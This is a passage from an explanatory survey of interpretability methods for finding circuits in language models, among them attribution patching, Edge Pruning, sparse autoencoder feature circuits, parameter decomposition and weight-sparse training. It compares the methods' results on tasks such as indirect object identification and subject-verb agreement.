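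Syed and colleagues also compared EAP's scores with the effects of real ablations in a small model that completes Python documentation. The fit was poor, with a straight line accounting for only about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27). Even so, EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, though they concede that such circuits are an imperfect standard. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

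Hanna and colleagues repaired the flat-slope problem with *integrated gradients*, an older technique that averages the slope over several points between the two prompts:

ΔL ≈ (ỹᵤ − yᵤ) · (1/m) · Σ ∇ᵥL( x̃ + (k/m)(x − x̃) ), for k = 1, …, m

Here x and x̃ are the token vectors of the original and corrupted prompts, so the model runs on blends of the two. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. If the edge in the example changes in proportion to the blend, the five slopes, taken at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the change of −5 gives −2, much closer to the true −2.5. This variant, EAP-IG, also works with KL divergence, because the slope is not zero on a blended prompt.

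EAP-IG improves greatly on EAP for some tasks. When GPT-2 small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's selections of 100 and 200 edges included so many heads with no incoming edges that no circuit remained after Hanna and colleagues removed the disconnected parts. EAP-IG gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the task depends on. On indirect object identification, though, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the full model's performance when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits based on actual ablation effects exceeded 80%.

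Most of the remaining error arises after the ablated component, according to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. A change in a head's output passes through all the later layers, and these can bend the response even if the head itself behaves almost linearly. The largest part of the error is

½ · δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, which measures how the slope itself changes. One additional backward pass per component yields this number. If it is small compared with the original estimate, the estimate is probably sound; if the two are similar in size, even the sign may be wrong. Zhang and Wang suggest computing the cheap scores for all components and correcting only the doubtful ones. Applied in five small steps instead of one, their correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion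 parameters.

Even if the estimates were perfect, each score would measure only the effect of removing one part while the rest stay in place. Two identical branches would therefore both score zero, and a ranking would discard both, whereas ACDC keeps one.

### Edge Pruning: a mask over edges

The method of Bhaskar and colleagues, Edge Pruning, evaluates edges in combination by training gates for all of them together. The model's weights stay frozen, and component *i* computes

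yᵢ = fᵢ( Σ [ zⱼᵢ·yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)·ỹⱼ ] ), summed over all earlier components *j*

where zⱼᵢ is the gate on the edge from *j* to *i*, yⱼ is the current output of *j*, and ỹⱼ is its output when the full model reads the corrupted prompt. This is the same mixture of original and replacement activations as in the previous section, with a hard concrete gate for each edge.

An ordinary transformer can't do this calculation because it keeps only one running sum in the residual stream. Two heads in the same layer read the same sum, but with edge gates one may need the true output of an earlier MLP and the other its corrupted output. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store all the components' outputs separately and build each component's input from them. They call this a *disentangled residual stream*, and it needs considerably more memory.

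The training loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a term that controls sparsity. Instead of charging a fixed price for each open gate, this term sets a target *t* for the share of edges removed. If *s* is the current share, it equals

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The optimiser adjusts the gates to make the total loss smaller, but it adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to make this term larger. As long as *s* is below *t*, the two multipliers grow, and so does the pressure to remove edges. The target starts at 0 and rises gradually over most of training. Since *s* usually settles slightly below *t*, Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a final target above 1, which no circuit can reach.

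Edge gates alone did not easily reach high sparsity, so the method also gives each node a gate. An edge is open only if its own gate and its source node's gate are both open, so training can remove many edges at once by closing a node's gate. At the end, the method rounds all the gates to 0 or 1.

### Three methods on the same task

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using a version of indirect object identification with 30 different sentence templates. All the circuits left out 96.6% of the edges, so each kept about 1,100. The times are for one H100, a graphics processor for data centres:

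| Method | 200 examples: KL | Time | 400 examples: KL | Time | 100,000 examples: KL | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

With 200 examples, EAP took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours. At this size, only Edge Pruning found a circuit that did better than choosing randomly between the two names, which Bhaskar and colleagues say gives a divergence of 0.69.

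At 100,000 examples, ACDC was too slow to run, and Edge Pruning became faster than EAP. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with the size of the dataset, because it always trains for 3,000 steps of 32 examples, or 96,000 examples in all. It uses each example hundreds of times when the dataset is small and about once when there are 100,000. EAP has to process every example, which took more than three hours. Its circuits did not improve with more data, which suggests that they were limited by its approximation rather than by a shortage of examples.

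The comparison favours Edge Pruning in some ways. Edge Pruning minimises the same KL divergence used as the score, EAP can't use KL at all, and the comparison left out EAP-IG. The gap also depends on the task. All three methods scored fairly close together at moderate sparsity when the task used a single sentence template or only required the model to choose a pronoun. KL is also an imperfect measure. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that KL gives the better score to the worse of two equally large circuits in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the discovery method.

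Edge Pruning can find different circuits on different runs. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the search with 12 random seeds on three tasks. The circuits' size and KL divergence barely changed, but the edges shared by a typical pair made up 50–70% of all the edges found in either circuit. Two circuits of equal size would therefore share between two thirds and four fifths of their edges. Some edges seem to be indispensable, while others have substitutes that work equally well.

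### Circuits known in advance

Nobody knows the true circuit for indirect object identification, so a good score can't show that a method has found it. *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a working transformer, provides test cases with known circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two of them: a 2-layer model that reports what fraction of the symbols so far are x's, and a 3-layer model that reverses a list. It recovered both circuits perfectly.

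This result does not distinguish Edge Pruning from ACDC. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC also recovers both circuits perfectly, at any threshold above zero, when the ablation replaces activations with zeros, as Bhaskar and colleagues' did. When Conmy and colleagues instead substituted activations from a corrupted input, ACDC performed poorly on the same two models, so the choice of ablation mattered more than the size of the problem. Edge Pruning also needed some tuning on the list-reversing model, because it easily removed too many edges or too few. Someone who knows the correct circuit can tell which has happened, but an ordinary model has no known circuit to check against.

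### A circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model

To show that Edge Pruning works on larger models, Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 code-writing model with about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)" and answer True or False. They used two prompts, one with an instruction and one with three worked examples. Each search ran for about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

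| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Agreement with model, instruction | Agreement with model, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

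Each circuit comes within 2.75 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on its own type of prompt, using less than 0.04% of the model's edges. The results are less impressive in the agreement columns, which show how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. Accuracy measures only how many answers are right, so a circuit and the model can have similar accuracy while making different mistakes.

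The circuit found with the instruction disagrees with the model on 10% of the expressions. If both always answer True or False, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Their accuracies differ by 2.75 points, so the circuit must be wrong where the model is right on about 6.4% of expressions, and right where the model is wrong on about 3.6%. The model makes mistakes on 18% of expressions, so the circuit fails to reproduce a fifth of them. For the circuit found with examples, the same calculation gives almost a third.

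High agreement is also easy to achieve when there are only two possible answers. Two unrelated systems with accuracies of 82% and 79.25% would agree on about 69% of expressions if their mistakes were independent, because both are usually right. The circuit's 90% agreement is clearly better than this, but 69% is a more informative baseline than zero. Agreement also ignores confidence, so a circuit that gives True a probability of 51% counts as matching a model that gives it 99%.

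Bhaskar and colleagues conclude from the 653 shared edges that similar mechanisms handle both prompts. These edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit, while two random selections of the same sizes would on average share fewer than one edge. But exceeding chance is weak evidence of similar mechanisms, because any two circuits that read an expression and output True or False may need some of the same connections. A better comparison would be two searches with the same prompt and different seeds. On GPT-2 small, such pairs shared 50–70% of their combined edges, compared with 35% for the two CodeLlama circuits. The different prompts could account for this gap, but we can't tell how much of it they explain without repeated searches on CodeLlama.

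A thousand edges are still hard to read. In one small region, Bhaskar and colleagues found a head that attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it. A later head attends from the next operand back to the operator and uses the first head's result. They suspect that the pair computes the value of the expression, but say this needs further experiments.

### A common benchmark

The studies above used different prompts, models and scores, so their results are hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, test circuit-finding methods on indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small and three newer ones with up to 8 billion parameters. For a circuit C, the full model N and a measure *m* based on logit differences, they define faithfulness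 as

f = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )

where ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit restores nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The circuit–model distance, or CMD, is the area between the curve of *f* and the line at 1, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio, or CPR, is the area under the curve, so higher is better.

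EAP-IG performed best on average. On indirect object identification, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, against about 0.7 for random circuits. On the harder science questions, its circuits for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.22. Circuits made of whole nodes did badly, scoring between 0.18 and 0.69, because including a node means including all its outgoing edges. Measuring each edge's effect by actually ablating it gave the best score on GPT-2 small (0.02) but a poor one on Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion parameters (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because the method was slow, so they used fewer examples, or because the effects of removing single edges may not predict the effect of removing many together. They did not test Edge Pruning. Another mask-learning method, Uniform Gradient Sampling, was competitive on two of the three combinations of task and model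 where it could be run, but it needed too much memory for the larger models.

CMD depends little on circuits small enough for a person to study. The area gives every percentage point of circuit size equal weight, so circuits with more than a fifth of the edges determine 80% of the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges or below, and everything from 5% upwards, would have a CMD of about 0.03, the same as EAP and EAP-IG achieve on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In that model, 2% is 650 edges, many more than the 68 that ACDC kept for Greater-Than.

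In a public competition later that year, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), one team applied Edge Pruning to the benchmark, using EAP-IG's scores as the starting values for its gates. On the three combinations they entered, all with small models, this gave distances of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.07, against 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08 for EAP-IG alone. Averaging the result with three versions of EAP lowered the 0.07 to 0.04. Edge Pruning's large advantage of 2024 had disappeared, probably in part because it was compared with a stronger method and because the benchmark emphasizes large circuits.

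Another team resampled the training data and removed edges whose scores kept changing sign. This worked well on most tasks but did worse than plain EAP-IG on Llama's multiple-choice questions, with a distance of 0.45 compared to 0.14.

The averaged method also achieved the highest CPR on GPT-2 small, at 2.43. The full model scores 1 by definition, so these circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model does. They may help show which parts of the model promote the right answer, but they leave out the parts that weaken the model's preference for it.

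### Learning how to prune

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) instead trained a single pruning policy on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for the results of its actions. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the remaining edges out of one node, or stop. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls sharply if faithfulness drops below a target. Faithfulness is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the KL divergence with every edge cut.

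Khadka then froze the policy and applied it to seven behaviours it had not been trained on. It found circuits with 480 to 1,175 edges, and ablating each circuit destroyed the behaviour. Earlier researchers had identified the important components for six of the behaviours, and the circuits contained most or all of them. Briefly training the policy further on each behaviour made the circuits smaller and, in most cases, more faithful. The next table shows the smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.9 and the number of times each search ran the model. EAP-IG needs no further runs once it has computed its scores.

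| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 edges, 11,918 runs | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges, 2,528 runs |
| Greater-Than | 84 edges, 4,383 runs | 100 edges | 464 edges, 2,529 runs |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 edges, 4,155 runs | 100 edges | 390 edges, 2,422 runs |
| Simple syllogism | 108 edges, 7,682 runs | not reached with 3,000 | 290 edges, 2,446 runs |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. On the tenth, naming the capital of a country, it never got above 0.72. The run counts for MechRL exclude about 600,000 runs to train the policy and about 40,000 for further training on each new behaviour, such as the pronoun and the syllogism in the table. This further training alone takes more runs than ACDC's entire search. Khadka therefore claims only that a pruning procedure can carry over from one behaviour to another,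 not that it saves computation overall.

EAP-IG attribution scores undervalued edges that most of the policy's circuits depended on. Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept ranked too low for a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone, and deleting them reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours.

ACDC looks much better here than in the 2024 comparison, where it did not beat guessing on indirect object identification even with about 1,100 edges. Khadka used only 20 pairs of prompts for each behaviour and treated different phrasings as separate behaviours, while Bhaskar and colleagues mixed 30 templates in one dataset. Bhaskar and colleagues also found ACDC competitive when they used only one template. Khadka did not test Edge Pruning, so the evidence for its advantage on varied prompts still comes from the 2024 results.

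## Choosing the units a circuit is made of

The circuits described so far range from 26 attention heads to more than a thousand edges, but these sizes depend on what counts as a node, so the same computation can look much larger in one set of units than in another.

### Four nodes or one

Suppose that a layer has four neurons, each with the value 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular. A later component adds up the four values to choose between "are" and "is". A circuit made of neurons needs four nodes here, and zero-ablating any one of them removes a quarter of the signal. But the four values always move together, along the direction

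v₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½)

which has length 1. The plural activation, (1, 1, 1, 1), equals 2·v₁. A circuit made of directions therefore needs only one node, whose value is 2 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. The network is the same in both cases.

Which units give the smaller circuit depends on the network, and in some networks it is the neurons. Three more directions of length 1, all at right angles to v₁ and to one another, are v₂ = (½, ½, −½, −½), v₃ = (½, −½, ½, −½) and v₄ = (½, −½, −½, ½). If another network represents a plural subject with its first neuron alone, the activation is (1, 0, 0, 0). This is one node in a circuit of neurons, but it equals ½v₁ + ½v₂ + ½v₃ + ½v₄, so a circuit made of these directions needs four nodes.

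### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, searches for useful directions automatically. It is a separate network that learns to reproduce an activation vector x of the language model, whose own weights stay frozen. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. This gives the feature values fᵢ(x), most of which should be exactly 0. Its decoder then adds up one direction vᵢ per feature:

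x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here b is a constant vector and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises

size of ε(x) + λ · ( f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … )

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, an *L1 penalty*, rewards small feature values and so pushes most of them to zero. In the example with four neurons, an autoencoder could reproduce (1, 1, 1, 1) perfectly with four features, one per neuron, at a penalty of 4λ. It could also do so with a single feature along v₁, which has the value 2 and a penalty of only 2λ, so training favors this solution. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions.

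### Circuits made of features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained separate autoencoders for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a 2023 language model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the vector it reconstructed had dimensions. The reconstruction errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues kept each error in the graph as its own node, so that the features and errors together still add up to the model's exact activations.

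To build a circuit, they start with pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They use integrated gradients, the method of averaging slopes that EAP-IG also uses, to estimate how much this difference would change if a node took its value from the other prompt. They keep every node whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value, and select the edges in a similar way.

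On four kinds of sentence, circuits with fewer than 100 of these nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half of it. But the node count understates the size of the feature circuits, because an error node is a whole vector rather than a single value, and Marks and colleagues concede that it can't be fairly compared with a neuron. Performance fell severely when they removed the residual stream's errors from the circuits, so the errors contain information that the model uses and no feature explains. The scores cover only the third layer onwards, because the earliest components respond to particular words, which differed between the examples used to find the circuits and those used to test them.

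Marks and colleagues analysed in detail one circuit that handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer "managers". It has 86 nodes and two pathways. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundary of the clause "that the managers like" help carry this information past the clause. The algorithm is easy to follow, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21 on a scale where 1 matches the full model. They had set a high threshold to keep the diagram readable, and the resulting circuit did not account for most of the behaviour.

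A second experiment gives better evidence that the features affect the output in the way their labels suggest. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore learn gender instead of profession. Its circuit had 67 features. After looking at the texts that activated each one, the researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, for example because they promoted words associated with women, and ablated them. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

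| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means that gender no longer helps to predict the answer. Removing the features brought the figure close to 50% without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers could not do the same with neurons, because they found almost none of them interpretable. Instead, they used the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons in the table, which had the largest effect on gender predictions, but removing them worked less well than removing the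 features.

### Which numbers count as neurons

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single entry in an activation vector, including the vectors that an MLP writes to the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this choice made neurons look worse than they are. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Arora and colleagues take the numbers between the nonlinear function and the second matrix as their neurons, whereas earlier comparisons used the output of the second matrix.

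The nonlinear function plausibly explains the difference. If a vector only passes from one matrix to another, one can rotate its axes and adjust both matrices to match without changing the network's output, so its individual entries need not mean anything. A function that acts on each entry separately breaks this symmetry, because rotating the vector first would change the result. Training may therefore align meaningful quantities with individual neurons.

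Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with the same four kinds of sentence. For each kind, they ranked the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-ranked *k*, mean-ablated the rest and measured the logit difference on 40 new pairs. They report faithfulness, which should be 1, and completeness, which should be 0. Their completeness score is what remains of the behaviour when the circuit itself is ablated, so it measures necessity and differs from Wang and colleagues' completeness test. The autoencoder features came from Llama Scope, a public collection with eight times as many features as dimensions, and the circuits could include error nodes.

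With integrated gradients as the ranking method, circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. A better ranking method, *RelP*, closed the remaining gap. Like integrated gradients, RelP multiplies a change in activation by a slope, but it computes the slope on a version of the model with its nonlinear steps made linear around the current input. For example, Llama's MLPs use the function x·σ(x), and RelP treats σ(x) as a constant. At x = −1.28, the function's value is −0.28 but its curve is flat, so an ordinary gradient assigns the input a contribution of zero. RelP holds σ(x) at 0.22, which makes the slope 0.22, and multiplying that by −1.28 gives the correct contribution of −0.28.

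The top 200 or so neurons ranked by RelP gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in this experiment. Arora and colleagues tested the selected neurons in the original model, not the linear version. Neurons also have no reconstruction error and don't require training an autoencoder.

The result is about the number of nodes, not how easy they are to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that two hundred neurons are still too many to read comfortably, and they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness when starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. The comparison also depends on the autoencoders, since a better set of features could give smaller circuits.

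A case study offers some evidence that the neurons are meaningful. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which involves getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with a large effect and picked out 23 with informative descriptions, automatically generated by another system. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. These effects are convincing, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions, so we can't infer that the other 234 are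 equally clear. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours, which might make large circuits easier to summarise.

Circuits made of MLP neurons also don't explain attention. RelP holds the attention weights fixed, which determine how much each position draws on every other, and traces only the information that passes through them. In the sentence about the athlete, it can trace the subject's number from "athlete" to the position before the verb, but it can't show why the model attended to "athlete" instead of "managers".

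### Splitting the weights into components

Autoencoders divide up activations. A third approach divides up the weights that compute them, including the weights that determine attention. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Component *c* takes an input activation a, computes the number v_c·a, and adds that multiple of the vector u_c to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes v_c as the direction the component reads and u_c as the direction it writes. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons.

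A small auxiliary network predicts each component's *causal importance*, g, between 0 and 1, for the current input. Training then multiplies each component by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 may end up anywhere between absent and fully present. The components must add up to the original weights, and the masked network must reproduce the original output. A penalty pushes the importances towards 0, so that each input needs as few components as possible.

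The random masks are a stricter test than removing all the unimportant components at once. Suppose two components write 3 and −3 to the same place. Removing both changes nothing, so neither would seem to matter in an ordinary ablation. But a random mask might keep 0.9 of the first and 0.2 of the second, which leaves 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1 in the output. To prevent this error, training has to mark both as important.

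Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method only on very small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One of them computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so each function is spread over several neurons. The method split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 components, one per function. It split the matrix leading out of them into 50 components that were active together, which the researchers interpret as a single mechanism. An earlier method had divided that second matrix into about 100 pieces, and they believe this was a mistake caused by a badly chosen setting. Their own method also needs a suitable setting, because it gave several components per function when the penalty was too weak and poor reconstruction when it was too strong.

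### Components of a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a modified version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The main change is that training searches for the most damaging masks as well as using random ones. The final decomposition used 9,972 components across 24 weight matrices, and an average token position needed 205 of them, or about 2%.

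Running the model with only those components raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so the explanation misses much of what the model learned later. The components judged unimportant can also damage the model's output. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging mask, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable, since a mask can exploit random interference that never matters in practice, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

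The size of a circuit depended heavily on this test. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. With all but six components switched off, this rose to 0.895. But it fell below 0.0005 when an optimiser could turn the others partly back on in the most damaging combination. A circuit of 150 components, found with such attacks in place, kept the probability at 0.443. The six components promote "her", but they don't suppress other parts of the model that would predict something else.

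Components can explain some of the attention patterns that circuits of MLP neurons leave out. In the model's second layer, one component of the query weights and one of the key weights together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query component greatly reduced this attention. Most query and key components have weight in all six heads, so a circuit whose nodes are whole heads would split such a mechanism across several nodes. Each connection in the diagrams of these circuits is a gradient-based estimate of one component's influence on another for a particular prompt, so the diagram alone can't compute the model's output.

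### Counting connections inside the units

A component counts as one node even if it reads from and writes to thousands of neurons. In the example with four neurons, the direction v₁ is a single node but still needs four weights to reach the neurons. *Sparse weight decomposition*, which Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, limits these connections. It approximates a weight matrix as a product of two matrices that consist partly of zeros:

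W ≈ A·B, with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from some inputs and writes to some outputs. The method fits the entries to reproduce the matrix's output on a sample of real activations. Unlike stochastic parameter decomposition, it does not minimise the number of units needed for each input.

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and compared circuits on four tasks, including indirect object identification and Greater-Than. They compared sparse weight decomposition with a *transcoder*, a network with sparse features that learns to imitate an MLP, and with a variant of the 2026 parameter decomposition. They matched the methods so that each replacement had almost the same effect on the model's loss before any pruning. Sparse weight decomposition needed fewer connections to preserve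 the behaviour, and fewer to destroy it by ablation, while using less than 1% as much data to construct the units. The pattern also held in the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Exact factorisations with dense units needed more connections, so splitting the matrix into units does not by itself explain the reduction.

Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with factorised versions. The small errors accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, close to the 3.45 of a model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. Factorising the matrices and adjusting the entries took 20.6 million tokens in total, against 2.9 billion for training the other model. But they adjusted the entries to predict the next token, not to match GPT-2, so the resulting network may have learned to compute some things differently. Their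 circuit scores would not reveal this, because the scores measure how well a circuit preserves the behaviour of the replacement network, not GPT-2's. The nonlinear functions also remain between the matrices, and the researchers found that units feeding into them often interact, so a unit's effect can depend on which others are active.

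## Training with sparse weights to get smaller circuits

A trained network's computation may be tangled whatever units researchers use to describe it, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. In an ordinary transformer, each MLP neuron reads all the *channels* (individual numbers) of the residual stream vector, so the model can spread a concept over hundreds of channels without any disadvantage. When a neuron can read only a few channels, a widely spread concept uses up connections that could lower the loss elsewhere, so training tends to keep each concept in one place.

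### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, with eight layers and 2,048 channels in most experiments. The team used larger language models to generate the code that the models were trained on. In each training step, the optimiser updates all the weights as usual. The program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix, the same fraction in every matrix, and sets the rest to zero.

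Suppose a matrix has four entries and only two may be nonzero after each update. After one update they are 0.90, 0.015, 0.002 and −0.001, so the last two are set to zero. The next update changes the four to 0.90, 0.004, 0.006 and 0. The third entry is now larger than the second, so it is kept and the second becomes zero. A discarded connection can return if it becomes useful because the optimiser still computes gradients for the zero weights.

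Training starts with a dense model. The limit on nonzero weights then tightens steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest ones. The limit also applies to the token vectors and the constants that each layer adds, but not to a dense table that adjusts the output scores according to the latest token alone. Without this table, the model would have to use its few weights to store which tokens commonly follow each other.

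Gao and colleagues also limit the activations. Wherever they define nodes in the model, they keep only the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. This applies to what each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, but not to the stream itself. A moderate limit improved the tradeoff between the model's loss and the size of its circuits, but a severe one made it worse.

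### Sixteen times fewer edges

Each of the 20 test tasks depends on something earlier in the code. In one task, the model has to choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. In another, it chooses between `in` and a colon, depending on whether a loop began with "for" or "while". The team pruned each model with the step gates described earlier to find the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15. An *edge* is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. The main measure is the number of edges, averaged over the tasks with a geometric mean so that one huge circuit does not dominate.

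Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same pretraining loss. Matching the loss matters because a weaker model could have simpler circuits just from doing less. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, and the ratio was similar at other target losses.

The circuits also passed a test of necessity. When the team ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the sparse model intact, performance on the task collapsed. All these tests rely on mean ablation, whose limits the next section discusses. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but argues that the circuits may not show how the model computes its answers. A later section returns to this objection.

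The trade-off between capability and circuit size depends on the total number of weights and the number that are nonzero. With the total fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller. A wider model has more possible places to put the same number of connections, with fewer per neuron. Longer training helped less, because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The team also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

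A circuit with few edges can still be hard to understand if its nodes carry information in their exact values. Gao and colleagues tested for this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. Many circuits still worked, although the results were noisy. Wider models tended to tolerate the change better, but so did models with more nonzero weights, which tend to have larger circuits. The sparsest model is therefore not necessarily the easiest to understand.

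### How a model closes a string

The team studied three circuits by hand, in two models, at a cost of about one researcher-day each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these are favourable examples. The smallest has 12 nodes and 9 edges and decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Given `print("hello`, the model should continue with `")`. The opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, either `("` or `('`. Gao and colleagues and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, describe the steps as follows:

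1. The token's vector uses one residual channel for a double quotation mark and another for a single one.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these channels. One writes to channel 985, which is positive after either kind of mark and so detects an opening quotation mark. The other writes to channel 460, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. Its query at the final position is a positive constant.
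4. The head's output goes to a fifth channel, which makes the matching closing mark more likely.

The attention weights depend on the query multiplied by each position's key. Because the query is constant, the head attends wherever channel 985 is high. For illustration, suppose the query is 1 and the key is 10 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The softmax then gives the quotation mark a weight of e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 9), or 99.96%. So the head copies the value of channel 460 from that position almost unchanged, even when other words lie in between.

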